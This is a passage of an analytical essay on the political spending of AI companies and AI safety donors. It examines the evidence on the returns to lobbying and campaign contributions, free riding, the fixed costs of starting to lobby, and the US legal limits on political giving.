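One possible aim is to block all the states' AI laws at once. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech reported in *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If each of the three laws costs as much as the estimate for New York's RAISE Act, avoiding their continuing costs for three years would save 15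 developers between $2 million and $85 million. The true saving would be lower, because one safety plan can meet much of what several states require. Preemption is therefore not worth much to developers as a way of avoiding paperwork, but it is worth more if they expect the states to pass much stricter laws during those three years.

A law's total cost can depend more on how many businesses it covers than on how strict it is. California's economists estimated the cost of new privacy rules that require risk assessments and let consumers opt out of automated decisions. The two requirements would cost businesses about $1 billion in the first year and $156 million to $312 million in each later year, or $2.4 billion to $3.9 billion over ten years. Rinehart's ten-year totals add up to $22 billion to $35 billion, but they seem to contain an error, since they are about nine times the sum of the yearly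 costs he quotes. Even the lower range is far above the cost of the RAISE Act, because tens of thousands of businesses would have to comply. Each would pay only around $100,000 over the decade, so it would have little reason to hire its own lobbyist.

### Comparison with other industries

Nobody can calculate V for every company, but revenue is public and allows a rough comparison. The table uses revenue from the companies' annual results. The lobbying figures for General Motors, Pfizer and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are approximate.

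| Company | Revenue | Federal lobbying in a year | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717 billion (2025) | $17.9 million | $25 |
| Alphabet | $403 billion (2025) | $13.1 million | $33 |
| Microsoft | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $9.4 million | $33 |
| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | $26.3 million | $131 |
| General Motors | $187 billion (2024) | $10–20 million | $50–110 |
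| Pfizer | $64 billion (2024) | $10–15 million | $160–240 |
| Coinbase | $6.6 billion (2024) | About $3 million | About $500 |

Relative to revenue, the big technology companies other than Meta lobby less than the carmaker, and all four lobby less than Pfizer. Pfizer needs the government to approve its medicines, and public programmes pay for many of them, so more of its revenue depends on federal decisions. Amazon's revenue comes mostly from retail and cloud computing, which AI policy barely affects.

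Smaller companies tend to have higher ratios of lobbying to revenue because a lobbying office has fixed costs. This probably explains part of Coinbase's figure, and it also applies to the AI developers. At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend $7.9 million a year on lobbying. That is about $390 per $1 million of revenue if its annual revenue is $20 billion, or about $160 if it is $50 billion. Either figure is closer to Pfizer's or Coinbase's than to Amazon's.

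Lobbying is also a poor measure of what the cryptocurrency industry spends on politics. Its super PACs spent $170 million in the 2026 elections, equal to 2.6 percent of Coinbase's 2024 revenue, although other companies contributed part of the money. Cryptocurrency companies may have had more at stake relative to their size, since US regulators had questioned whether much of their business was legal.

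Every company in the table spends less than 0.1% of its revenue on federal lobbying. AI companies do not look unusual by this measure, so explanations specific to AI, such as the industry's youth, cannot account for most of the gap.

### Private and public stakes

A company's V includes only its own gains and losses. AI policy also affects people who neither own AI companies nor buy from them, and a serious accident could harm a great many of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that any sound system of governance must make developers bear at least a meaningful part of such harms. Until a system does so, a developer's V will leave out most of the harm.

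Bankruptcy also limits how much of the harm a company can be made to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, even if it causes a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion.

An invented example shows how this affects the contest. Suppose a safety rule would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which would prevent $1 billion of damage on average. A company would bear 5 percent of the damage, so the rule is worth $50 million to it, but complying would cost it $200 million. Blocking the rule would save the company $150 million on balance but cost society as a whole $800 million.

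If everyone else could act together, they would have $950 million at stake. By the formula for unequal stakes, they would spend about $112 million against the company's $18 million, and the rule would pass 86 percent of the time. But the benefit is only about $3 per person in the United States, and hardly anyone will campaign for $3. If the only opponent is a donor who would pay up to $10 million for a win, the company spends about $9 million and the donor $600,000. The company then blocks the rule 94 percent of the time, even though the harm is the same size as before.

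Companies' calculations also leave out public benefits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that competition may leave most of the economic value of AI with its users instead of its developers. If a badly designed rule kept a useful product off the market, the developer would lose its profit, but its customers might lose much more. The developer would therefore spend too little on fighting the rule from the public's point of view, for the same reason it would spend too little on supporting a good safety rule.

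The size of a possible catastrophe is a poor guide to how much political spending to expect. A donor can't spend more than they own, even if they value a good rule far more than any company does.

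## Does political money change policy?

The simplest answer to Tullock's question is that groups spend little on politics because money has little effect on policy. Research on votes in Congress mostly supports this. But economists studying particular tax breaks, grants and energy policies have estimated returns from about 140 percent to 22,000 percent. Both sets of results can be roughly right, because lobbying that barely changes a policy's odds can still be profitable. If a law is worth $500 million to a company, raising its chance of passing by a twentieth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

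For a long time, political scientists who looked for an effect of money on policy mostly failed to find one, although most people believe the effect is large. Weschle (2024), in *Campaign Finance*, cites a 2015 survey in which 85 percent of respondents said legislators at least sometimes promote policies that directly help their donors. State legislators seemed to agree, since only 13 percent said in a 2002 survey that contributions had no effect on bills.

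### Votes in Congress

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC contributions change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four cases, either the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance or legislators who received more money supported the donor less.

Counting the articles can't settle whether money changes policy, partly because many of them gave too little information to show how large the effects were. Interest groups also often give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. And they may give to a legislator because of an earlier helpful vote, in which case the vote caused the contribution.

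Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore ran their own test, comparing contributions to House members from 1978 to 1994 with the members' scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber picks 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scores every member from 0 to 100 by how often they voted its way. Among members of the same party from politically similar districts, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30 points.

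Even the 2 points disappeared in comparisons of the same legislator across years. Members did not vote with the Chamber more often when they received more corporate money than before. Scores from five other organisations, including a union federation and an environmental group, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that contributions rarely change votes on the House floor, but a lot of policy never reaches a floor vote. An NPR report carried by WFDD points out that lobbyists probably have the most influence while a bill is being drafted. A company that gets a helpful clause into a popular bill does not need to change anyone's vote.

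### Changing who gets elected

A legislator's party matters much more than contributions do, so donors might do better to influence who wins the seat. Ansolabehere and colleagues expected little from this too, citing estimates that an extra $100,000 changes the result of a typical House race by at most one percentage point.

Recent work suggests that a big donor can be worth more to a candidate than the donor's own cheques. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to congressional candidates when one of their largest donors died. Donors choose to back likely winners, but they do not choose when to die, so deaths help separate a donor's effect from the candidate's existing chances. Losing a top donor lowered a candidate's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 9.5 points in tight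 races. Legislators who lost a donor also moved closer to their party's line, so the donor had perhaps been pulling them away from it.

The effect depended little on how much the donor had given directly. Other donors gave less after the death, and PACs and super PACs bought less advertising. Battaglini and colleagues think that others take a prominent donor's support as a sign that a candidate is worth backing. If they are right, dividing a policy's value by one donor's recorded spending exaggerates the return, because it leaves out the money others spent as a result of that donor's support.

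### Giving as participation

If contributions do not buy votes, people must have other reasons for giving billions of dollars. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most of this giving is a way of taking part in politics, by people who care about a cause, enjoy an election or were asked by a friend.

If this theory is right, giving should depend on donors' incomes and not on what the government has to hand out. The economists tested this on elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000. Campaign spending per person grew roughly in line with personal income. Once they took income into account, the size of the state's budget made no difference, although it should matter a great deal to anyone giving as an investment.

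Rich executives behaved much like other donors. In 1997 and 1998, 94 top executives at 12 large companies gave about 0.05 percent of their pay to politics, while campaigns in 2000 cost about 0.04 percent of national income. Large companies also gave far more to charity than to campaigns. Fifteen of them gave $1.6 billion to charities in one year and $16 million to campaigns.

*Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso 2025) shows that corporate leaders donate partly to gain influence, not only to take part in politics. Using records on 401,557 leaders from 1999 to 2018, Teso found that they gave 11 percent more to a member of Congress who joined a committee that dealt with their company's business. An ordinary supporter would have no reason to do this. But he estimates that the wish for influence added only $20 million to their donations over those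 years, or about $50 per leader.

The participation theory explains lobbying less well, since few people lobby for enjoyment. It also poorly explains why some AI companies and investors put millions of dollars into super PACs.

### The 22,000 percent return

The best-known estimate of a high return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax break. Congress gave US companies one year to bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, divided what companies saved by what they spent on lobbying and found a return of more than $220 for every $1. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large companies spent $283 million and saved $62 billion. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian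 Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

The calculation credits lobbying with the whole tax break, which probably overstates its effect. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) explains that Congress was about to save some $50 billion by repealing an illegal export subsidy. An election was coming, and politicians were looking for a way to use the money to help business. If the tax break already had a 50 percent chance of passing and lobbying raised this to 60 percent, the lobbying was worth a tenth of $62 billion, or about $22 for every $1 spent. It would have paid for itself even by raising the chance half a percentage point.

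Chen and colleagues tried to improve on the $220 figure by asking whether companies that lobbied more also saved more. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the companies with the most profits abroad had the most reason to lobby. So they used what economists call an instrument, in this case something that affected a company's lobbying without affecting its foreign profits. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had received the most money from the company. A company with a conservative ally should need to lobby less for a tax cut, since the ally already wants one.

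With this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32 million in tax savings for the median company. That is about a seventh of the earlier estimate, and Chen and colleagues regard it as an upper bound. The figure is still hard to interpret because any company with foreign profits could use the tax break, whether or not it had lobbied. A company's extra $1 million could therefore lower its tax bill only by making the law more likely to pass or more generous for everyone.

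### Cities and committees

Grants avoid this problem because the government pays them to a particular recipient. *Cities as Lobbyists* (Goldstein and You, 2017) used more than 13,800 lobbying reports from US cities between 1999 and 2012. It used direct flights to Washington, which make lobbying trips easier, as an instrument for lobbying. It estimated that 1 percent more lobbying brought a city 1.02 percent more in earmarks, funds that Congress directs to a named project, and 0.47 percent more in grants from the 2009 Recovery Act, an economic stimulus law.

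The return in dollars can be much larger than these percentages suggest. A city that spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $2 million in earmarks would get about $20,000 more by spending another $1,000.

But the method assumes that direct flights affect federal funding only through lobbying. A city with good flights to Washington probably also has a larger economy and better-connected politicians. *The Returns to Lobbying* used local house prices as the instrument instead, because cities that expected to lose property tax revenue in the housing crisis lobbied harder for federal money. It found no sign of an overall effect on earmarks. Both instruments are reasonable, but their results differ so much that neither estimate deserves much confidence.

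*Long-Term Political Connections and the Returns to Corporate Lobbying* (Andrieu and Cutinelli-Rendina, 2026) estimates that 10 percent more lobbying raised the sales of listed US companies by about 1.1 percent between 2000 and 2016. The estimate is based on legislators' moves between committees. Companies keep supporting the same legislators for years, and when one of those legislators moves to a new committee, the company tends to start lobbying on that committee's subjects.

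If that estimate applied to Meta in 2025, another $2.6 million of lobbying would bring in about $2.2 billion of sales, and Meta would surely have spent the extra money already. The estimate may hold for companies with small lobbying budgets, but it can't be a guide to what the largest spenders would gain from spending more.

### Tiny effects on large prizes

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, measured how lobbying affects a policy's chance of being enacted. She followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, tracking each from bill to bill because a policy can reappear in another bill after the first one fails. Congress enacted 45 of them.

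Kang treated lobbying as a contest between four coalitions, representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewable energy. If only one coalition lobbies, and it supports a policy, the chance of enactment in her model is:

(π + βs^γ) / (1 + βs^γ)

Here π is the chance without lobbying, s is the coalition's spending, β measures how effective the spending is, and γ measures how quickly the effect grows as spending rises. If the coalition opposes the policy, the chance is π / (1 + βs^γ), with a separate β for opponents. The table gives Kang's estimates for the situations where lobbying has the most effect. The dollar values are for a policy worth $500 million to the coalition.

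| Spending | Change in odds, supporter | Value | Change in odds, opponent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $25,000 | 0.12 points | $600,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.40 points | $2 million |
| $3 million | 0.05 points | $250,000 | 1.19 points | $6 million |

Across all 538 policies, lobbying changed the chance of enactment by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents offset some of each other's efforts. Yet Kang estimates that the lobbying coalitions earned an average return of 137 to 152 percent, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to them.

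The same figures show the gap between average and marginal returns. Doubling the budget increases the effect by only about a fifth. A supporter who spends $66,000 gets $85,000 in expected value. Raising the budget to $3 million would cost an extra $2.9 million and add only $165,000 in value.

But nobody can observe what a policy is worth to a coalition or how much the coalition spent on it, so Kang estimated both partly by assuming that each coalition spends until its next dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Because the model assumes the coalitions spent the right amount, we can't use her results to judge whether they should have spent more. The results do show that small budgets and high average returns can go together, as in the earlier example of a company with two equally sensible budgets.

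### What investors think a friendly politician is worth

Researchers can test whether contributions buy valuable favours, without relying on a model of lobbying, by checking whether a company's shares rise when a politician it has funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch did this in their 2020 paper *Quid Pro Quo?*, which they describe in a Cato Institute brief. They compared companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost, because luck largely decides very close elections.

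Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. A candidate's win raised a donor company's value by 0.05 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the economists could rule out an effect of more than 0.3 percent. They found much the same when they compared share prices with betting odds during 119 Senate campaigns.

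These numbers are compatible with an excellent return on contributions, so they don't prove that contributions are worthless. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 in an election cycle. For that company, an effect of 0.3 percent on its value would be worth $3 million, or 800 times what it gave to all its candidates. Even an effect of 0.05 percent would be worth $500,000. The study does show that one more friendly politician makes almost no difference to the value of a large company.

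The test could also miss some influence. A company that backed the loser can start giving to the winner the next day, and would then be hurt little by the loss. Powerful committee chairs rarely face close elections, so the main comparison leaves most of them out.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found a much larger gap, 1.7 to 6.8 percent of a company's value, between companies that backed winners and those that backed losers. It used close special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between regular elections. Little else happens in politics on the same day, which is an advantage, but the result from 18,744 races is more believable. Close special elections are rare, so a few unusual cases could drive Akey's result, which would also mean that a single seat in Congress is worth at least $17 million to a $1 billion company.

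*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports no apparent reaction in share prices to major rulings on campaign finance, even though these affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving. This also suggests that donations don't earn enormous returns, because if they did, new limits on them should have hurt the companies that gave most.

### Winners are easier to study

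Economists who calculate the return on lobbying for a tax break usually start with one that passed, which leaves out the campaigns that failed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

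One of the failures was a campaign to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes repeal as an issue with everything in its favour. Nearly 100 groups wanted to end the tax, they had money and a former White House counsel to lobby for them, and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities and never got to it. By the next session the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable had gone, and the groups got nothing for the money they had spent on the bill.

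Failures like this lower the average return on lobbying, but they don't cancel out the return from the 2004 tax holiday on their own. If ten coalitions had each spent $283 million and only one had won its $62 billion, the average return would still have been $22 for every $1. Lobbying would lose money only if there were more than 200 equally expensive failures for each success. The bigger source of error is probably crediting lobbying with laws that would have passed anyway.

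Published studies could also overstate the effect of political money, because a return of 22,000 percent makes headlines, while an economist who finds that a lobbying campaign achieved nothing may never write it up. Nobody knows how many null results are missing. The problem is probably worse for studies of single laws than for studies of votes in Congress, where journals have published null results for decades.

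Money may also look weak because rich groups often oppose each other. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the two sides of an issue usually had similar resources, since businesses and citizen groups often ended up as allies. One side had a large advantage on only 19 of the 98 issues. Of those, the richer side won six of the seven where it defended existing policy and five of the twelve where it wanted change. The sample is small, but money seems to matter more when the other side can't match it.

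Most of this research looks at one kind of spending at a time, as *The Market for Political Influence* points out. ProMarket's *The Myth That Lobbying and Campaign Giving Are the Same* (2026) reports that different groups often do the lobbying and the campaign giving, so this approach may be fine for most organisations, but it is a problem for the biggest spenders. Copenhagen Business School's *New study shows that firms systematically donate to politicians* reports that only 5 percent of listed US companies both lobby and donate to campaigns, but that these companies account for 89 percent of the money. A study of their contributions alone would miss any benefit that depends on combining contributions with lobbying.

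### Where money does most

Political money seems to be most effective when it is spent to defend existing policy, to win a narrow provision, or to influence an issue that few voters follow. The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others.

A new federal law has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Kang estimates that spending $66,000 against a policy has more than 20 times the effect of spending the same amount for it. Similarly, Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying on the climate bill Congress considered in 2009 was significantly more effective when done by companies that expected to lose money from the bill than by those that expected to gain.

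It is less certain that a dollar has more effect when spent defending existing policy than when spent trying to change it. Kang's estimate of the effect of $3 million in opposition spending is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, and the difference between supporters and opponents disappeared when she used another formula for the odds. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that going from few resources relative to opponents to many raised defenders' chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent, and challengers' from 17 to 32 percent. These gains are similar in size, so the defenders' advantage may come mostly from their much higher initial chance of success.

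Narrow provisions, such as the tax holiday and the cities' earmarks, have the strongest record of success, at least among the cases people have studied. A narrow provision rarely divides the parties, and legislators can add it to a larger bill that is going to pass anyway. Kang gives the example of a solar energy tax credit, which failed as part of an energy bill and then became law in the 2008 bank bailout. Of the 440 failed bills in her data, 87 contained policies that Congress later enacted.

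The argument that money has more influence on low-salience issues, which voters neither notice nor care much about, rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Legislators mostly follow their voters and their party, so money should matter more where neither has a view. But the phone tax shows that obscurity can also hurt a group's chances. Obscurity helps a group that wants nothing to happen or needs one line in somebody else's bill, while a group that needs Congress to spend time on a separate law has to draw attention to its issue.

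Companies have the advantage of defending the status quo when they oppose new federal AI safety rules. But when they ask Congress to preempt state AI laws, they need a new law, and safety groups can win by blocking it. Industry money probably has the most influence on the details of a bill, such as the definition of a covered model or the revenue above which a developer has to comply. These details can decide whether a law affects a company at all, and few voters will ever read them.

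Low returns therefore explain a good part of Tullock's puzzle. There is little reason to spend $10 billion on a contest in which the first few hundred thousand dollars have most of the effect. But if those first dollars are so profitable, more groups should be spending them. In *Gaps in state funding mean that liberal cities in conservative states*, Goldstein and You (2018) found that only 42 percent of cities with more than 25,000 people had filed even one lobbying report in 14 years, and wondered why the others had not. Kang suspects that many companies lack access to officials, or that those with a common interest have trouble organising to pay for lobbying.

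## Does each company and donor wait for others to pay?

Free riding, or leaving others to pay for a shared benefit, explains much of why AI safety advocacy has so few funders. It explains less of why AI companies spend so little on shaping policy, because the largest ones have so much at stake that they should be willing to pay even if nobody else does.

### Olson's argument

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the theory in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. Until then, economists had mostly assumed that groups act on their common interests. In *collective action*, Olson (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. A farmer who pays dues to an organisation lobbying for the tariff gets the same higher price as one who pays nothing, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. A farmer who cares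 only about income therefore doesn't pay dues.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. If the members are identical, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own lobbying in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

Suppose five AI companies would share a $10 billion benefit equally if a federal law passed. Each company spends as though the benefit were only its own $2 billion share. If another dollar of lobbying would add $3 to the group's expected gain, the company considering it would get only 60 cents back, so it doesn't spend the dollar. The table uses the earlier formula for the best amount for a company to spend, and assumes that resistance to the law is equivalent to $100 million of opposing money.

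| Who gets the $10 billion | Total spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One company | $900 million | 90% |
| Five companies, $2 billion each | $347 million | 78% |
| Ten companies, $1 billion each | $216 million | 68% |
| 100 companies, $100 million each | Nothing | 0% |
| One company gets $6 billion, four get $1 billion each | $675 million | 87% |

In the last row, the largest company pays the whole $675 million. Each smaller company would then get back only 17 cents from spending another dollar, so the other four pay nothing and still share the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

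Olson thought groups could overcome free riding in two ways. Members of a small group notice when one of them stops paying, and they can bargain. The five equal companies in the table have good reason to make a deal, because together they would gain almost $700 million more in expected profit by acting as one. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which reward members who pay or punish those who don't. For example, some unions make membership a condition of employment, and US farm organisations get much of their membership by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay.

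### Free riding among AI companies

By this theory the AI industry should organise well, since a few companies and investors would collect most of the gain from favourable policy. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that four people did give $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The next largest donor named in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* is the investor Ronald Conway, who gave $500,000. The network's nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so other companies may have given more than these records show.

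Almost any AI developer that dislikes state rules would benefit from a light federal law, and most of them have given Leading the Future little or nothing on the public record. This is free riding, but it has not stopped the campaign, because four people still thought it was worth paying for.

They are not quite who Olson's theory predicts, though. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, probably has more at stake than Andreessen Horowitz. A venture capital firm may pay because it owns shares in many AI companies and so collects part of what each gains.

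The dates of the gifts suggest a bargain of the kind Olson described. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $25 million in August 2025, and the Brockmans gave $25 million three weeks later. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. The Brockmans were supposed to do the same, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give more. Nobody has published a matching agreement, so the equal amounts could be a coincidence. If there was an agreement, the other donors could not make Brockman keep to it.

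Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for them. OpenAI employees had criticised his gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. A donor to an unpopular campaign therefore loses reputation as well as money. Companies that stay out get the same policy and avoid both losses, which makes free riding more tempting than if only money were at stake.

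Companies sometimes share the cost. Google and Meta both back a super PAC that works on California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. A company also has no reason to wait for others when it wants something only for itself, such as a government contract or a revenue threshold that exempts it from a rule. We should therefore expect companies to spend more readily on their own lobbyists than on joint campaigns. We can't test this with public records, because lobbying reports don't separate spending on private favours from spending on shared ones.

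### Companies that want different things

AI companies do not all want the same policies. One dispute is over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026, 25 companies and groups signed a letter urging the US government not to crack down on these models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and that as leading sellers of closed models they would gain most from a crackdown. Not signing is weak evidence of opposition, but the companies' commercial interests clearly differ. They differ even among Leading the Future's funders, since Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter and OpenAI, where Brockman is president, did not.

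The industry is also divided over state rules. Leading the Future wants a federal framework that overrides them, while Anthropic has funded a group that opposes blocking state laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar split over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks from their models.

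Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic has called for tighter export controls. On liability, a model's developer and a business that builds a product on that model would each like the other to pay for accidents.

Some of the industry's money therefore cancels out. The clearest case is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran and lost. The two leading AI networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to The Intercept's analysis cited by Bot Mutiny. That was 42 percent of their spending in the primaries. Citation Needed's records show that Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million against Bores, so Public First's side presumably spent about $13 million supporting him.

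Disagreement does not necessarily make companies spend less. A rule that moved $1 billion of profit from closed developers to open ones would leave the industry's total profit unchanged, but the contest model predicts that both sides would spend heavily to influence it. Disagreement does make the spending less effective, because one side's money offsets the other's. It probably also reduces joint spending, because a trade association can't easily campaign for a policy that half its members oppose.

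### The cost of starting to lobby

*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed US companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that only 10 percent lobbied the federal government at any point in that period. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had lobbied the year before.

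The economists attribute this partly to the cost of getting started. A new entrant has to find good lobbyists, teach them about its business and learn which officials matter. In their model, a company starts lobbying only if this year's extra profit plus the value of already being established next year exceeds that cost. A company that already lobbies has paid it, so it can continue for a smaller benefit. Experience may also make lobbying more effective, which is another reason to stay.

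Large companies might lobby every year because they are large, so Kerr and colleagues looked for a sudden change in what companies wanted. In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Earlier laws had set the date of the cut, so it was not a response to lobbying at the time. Among 171 large companies that held many patents, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent in a year. All the companies that lobbied on it in 2004 had already lobbied on some issue in 2003. In the full sample of 3,260 companies, only Nike took up the issue between 2004 and 2006 without having lobbied on anything in the previous three years.

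Free riding could explain some of this, because a company without lobbyists could leave the work to Microsoft. But if free riding were the only cause, we would expect the companies with the most at stake to pay. Instead, some companies that hardly used the visas joined in because they already had lobbyists, while companies that depended heavily on the visas but had never lobbied stayed out, which fits better with a cost of starting to lobby.

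The cost of starting to lobby does not seem large. Companies that began lobbying during the study and continued spent a median of $74,000 in their first year, rising to about $200,000 later. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would use up most of what a typical business could save by defeating California's privacy rules. Fixed costs can therefore explain why thousands of smaller companies that use AI have no lobbyist of their own. Many small firms join associations instead, and the US Chamber of Commerce advertises that 96 percent of its members have 100 employees or fewer.

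Fixed costs may once have kept AI developers from lobbying in Washington too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have now paid them. If these companies behave like the ones in the study, they will keep lobbying even in years when Congress does little about AI.

### Paying for everyone's safety

AI safety advocacy benefits everyone, including people not yet born, who can't contribute. Self-interest gives each donor little reason to fund it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a $100 million campaign would lower the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in 10,000. A person who values their own life at $10 million would gain $1,000 on average, or a thousandth of a cent for each dollar the campaign costs. A billionaire who would pay $10 billion to stay alive would gain only one cent per dollar. But if all 340 million people in the United States valued their lives at $10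 million, the campaign would be worth $3,400 to them together for every dollar spent.

Protecting one more person from a disaster takes nothing away from anyone else, whereas each company gets less of the $10 billion when more companies share it. But no individual's share of the benefit from safety comes close to covering the cost of a campaign. A larger population is more likely to include a few people who are both very rich and unusually worried about strangers, and they can pay for a campaign that millions of others would never fund.

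Most safety funding comes from a few such donors. Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the $570 million on Manifund's list for 2025, much of it for research. In electoral politics, Anthropic has provided almost 40 percent of what Public First Action says it has raised, though a company's motives may not be purely altruistic. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a separate super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

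Altruistic donors can also free ride on one another. Suppose two foundations would each be willing to pay $5 million to save an advocacy group from closing. Each would prefer the other to pay, so that it could spend its own $5 million on something else. If both wait, the group closes, even though either would have saved it alone. Small donors may also be tempted to hold back when they expect the largest funder to fill any gap. If they are right, the field depends even more on that funder.

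This dependence ties the total to the wealth and opinions of a few people. If Coefficient Giving had halved its AI safety grants in 2025, the field would have lost about $200 million. Stan reports that in July 2026 some of OpenAI's staff together pledged just over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. It would take about 1,000 group pledges of that size to replace the lost grants.

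Funding can also rise quickly, and the OpenAI Foundation alone expected to add $250 million in 2026. One person's giving can change sharply in either direction, as Elon Musk's political giving shows. In the spring of 2025 he pledged to cut his political spending. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that between July and October 2026 he gave at least $276 million to help Republicans in the midterms, about three and a half times what the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. A donor with that much money could transform safety advocacy within months, and could withdraw just as quickly.

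Industry groups have the same problem. The Brockmans' second $25 million for Leading the Future did not arrive, a loss equal to a third of what its main super PAC had raised. But Leading the Future still had Andreessen and Horowitz, and the companies behind it have revenue and permanent lobbying offices. An advocacy nonprofit that loses its main funder may have to dismiss its staff. If lobbyists become more effective with experience, as Kerr and colleagues suggest, the nonprofit would lose that experience as well as a year's budget, and a new team would have to rebuild its relationships with officials.

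A few donors can at least agree on a plan and act quickly, which millions of small donors could not do. Without those few donors, even less money would probably go toward the public interest in AI safety.

### A single company's restraint

Free riding can't explain why one very large company spends so little. A policy that changed OpenAI's value by 1 percent would be worth about $10 billion to OpenAI alone. OpenAI is therefore in the same position as the single company in the table, which would spend $900 million no matter how much its rivals gained. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

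Dividing the $10 billion among five companies lowers total spending in the table by a factor of about 2.6, and dividing it among ten lowers it by a factor of about four. Both reductions are far too small to explain the gap.

Free riding has a stronger effect when policy is harder to change. If the resistance were equivalent to $2.5 billion, a united industry would spend $2.5 billion to win the $10 billion benefit. Five equal companies acting separately would spend nothing, because the first dollar would return only 80 cents to the company that spent it. But a single company with the full $10 billion at stake would still spend $2.5 billion, so free riding would not explain low spending by such a company.

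## Do legal limits hold the money down?

Legal limits are only a small part of why companies and billionaires spend so little on politics. US law caps gifts to candidates but not lobbying or election spending through super PACs. A company with $10 billion at stake could legally spend the $900 million estimated with the contest model. The law matters more for AI safety donors, because tax rules restrict lobbying by charities and nearly forbid it for private foundations.

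### What US law caps

The table shows the federal rules for the 2025–26 elections. The dollar limits come from the FEC's *Contribution limits*, and the ban on company gifts comes from its *Who can and can't contribute*.

| Spending | Limit |
|---|---|
| Individual to a candidate | $3,500 per election |
| Company PAC to a candidate | $5,000 per election |
| Individual to a PAC | $5,000 a year |
| Individual to a national party committee | $44,300 a year, with separate limits for buildings, conventions and legal costs |
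| Company's own money to a candidate | Banned |
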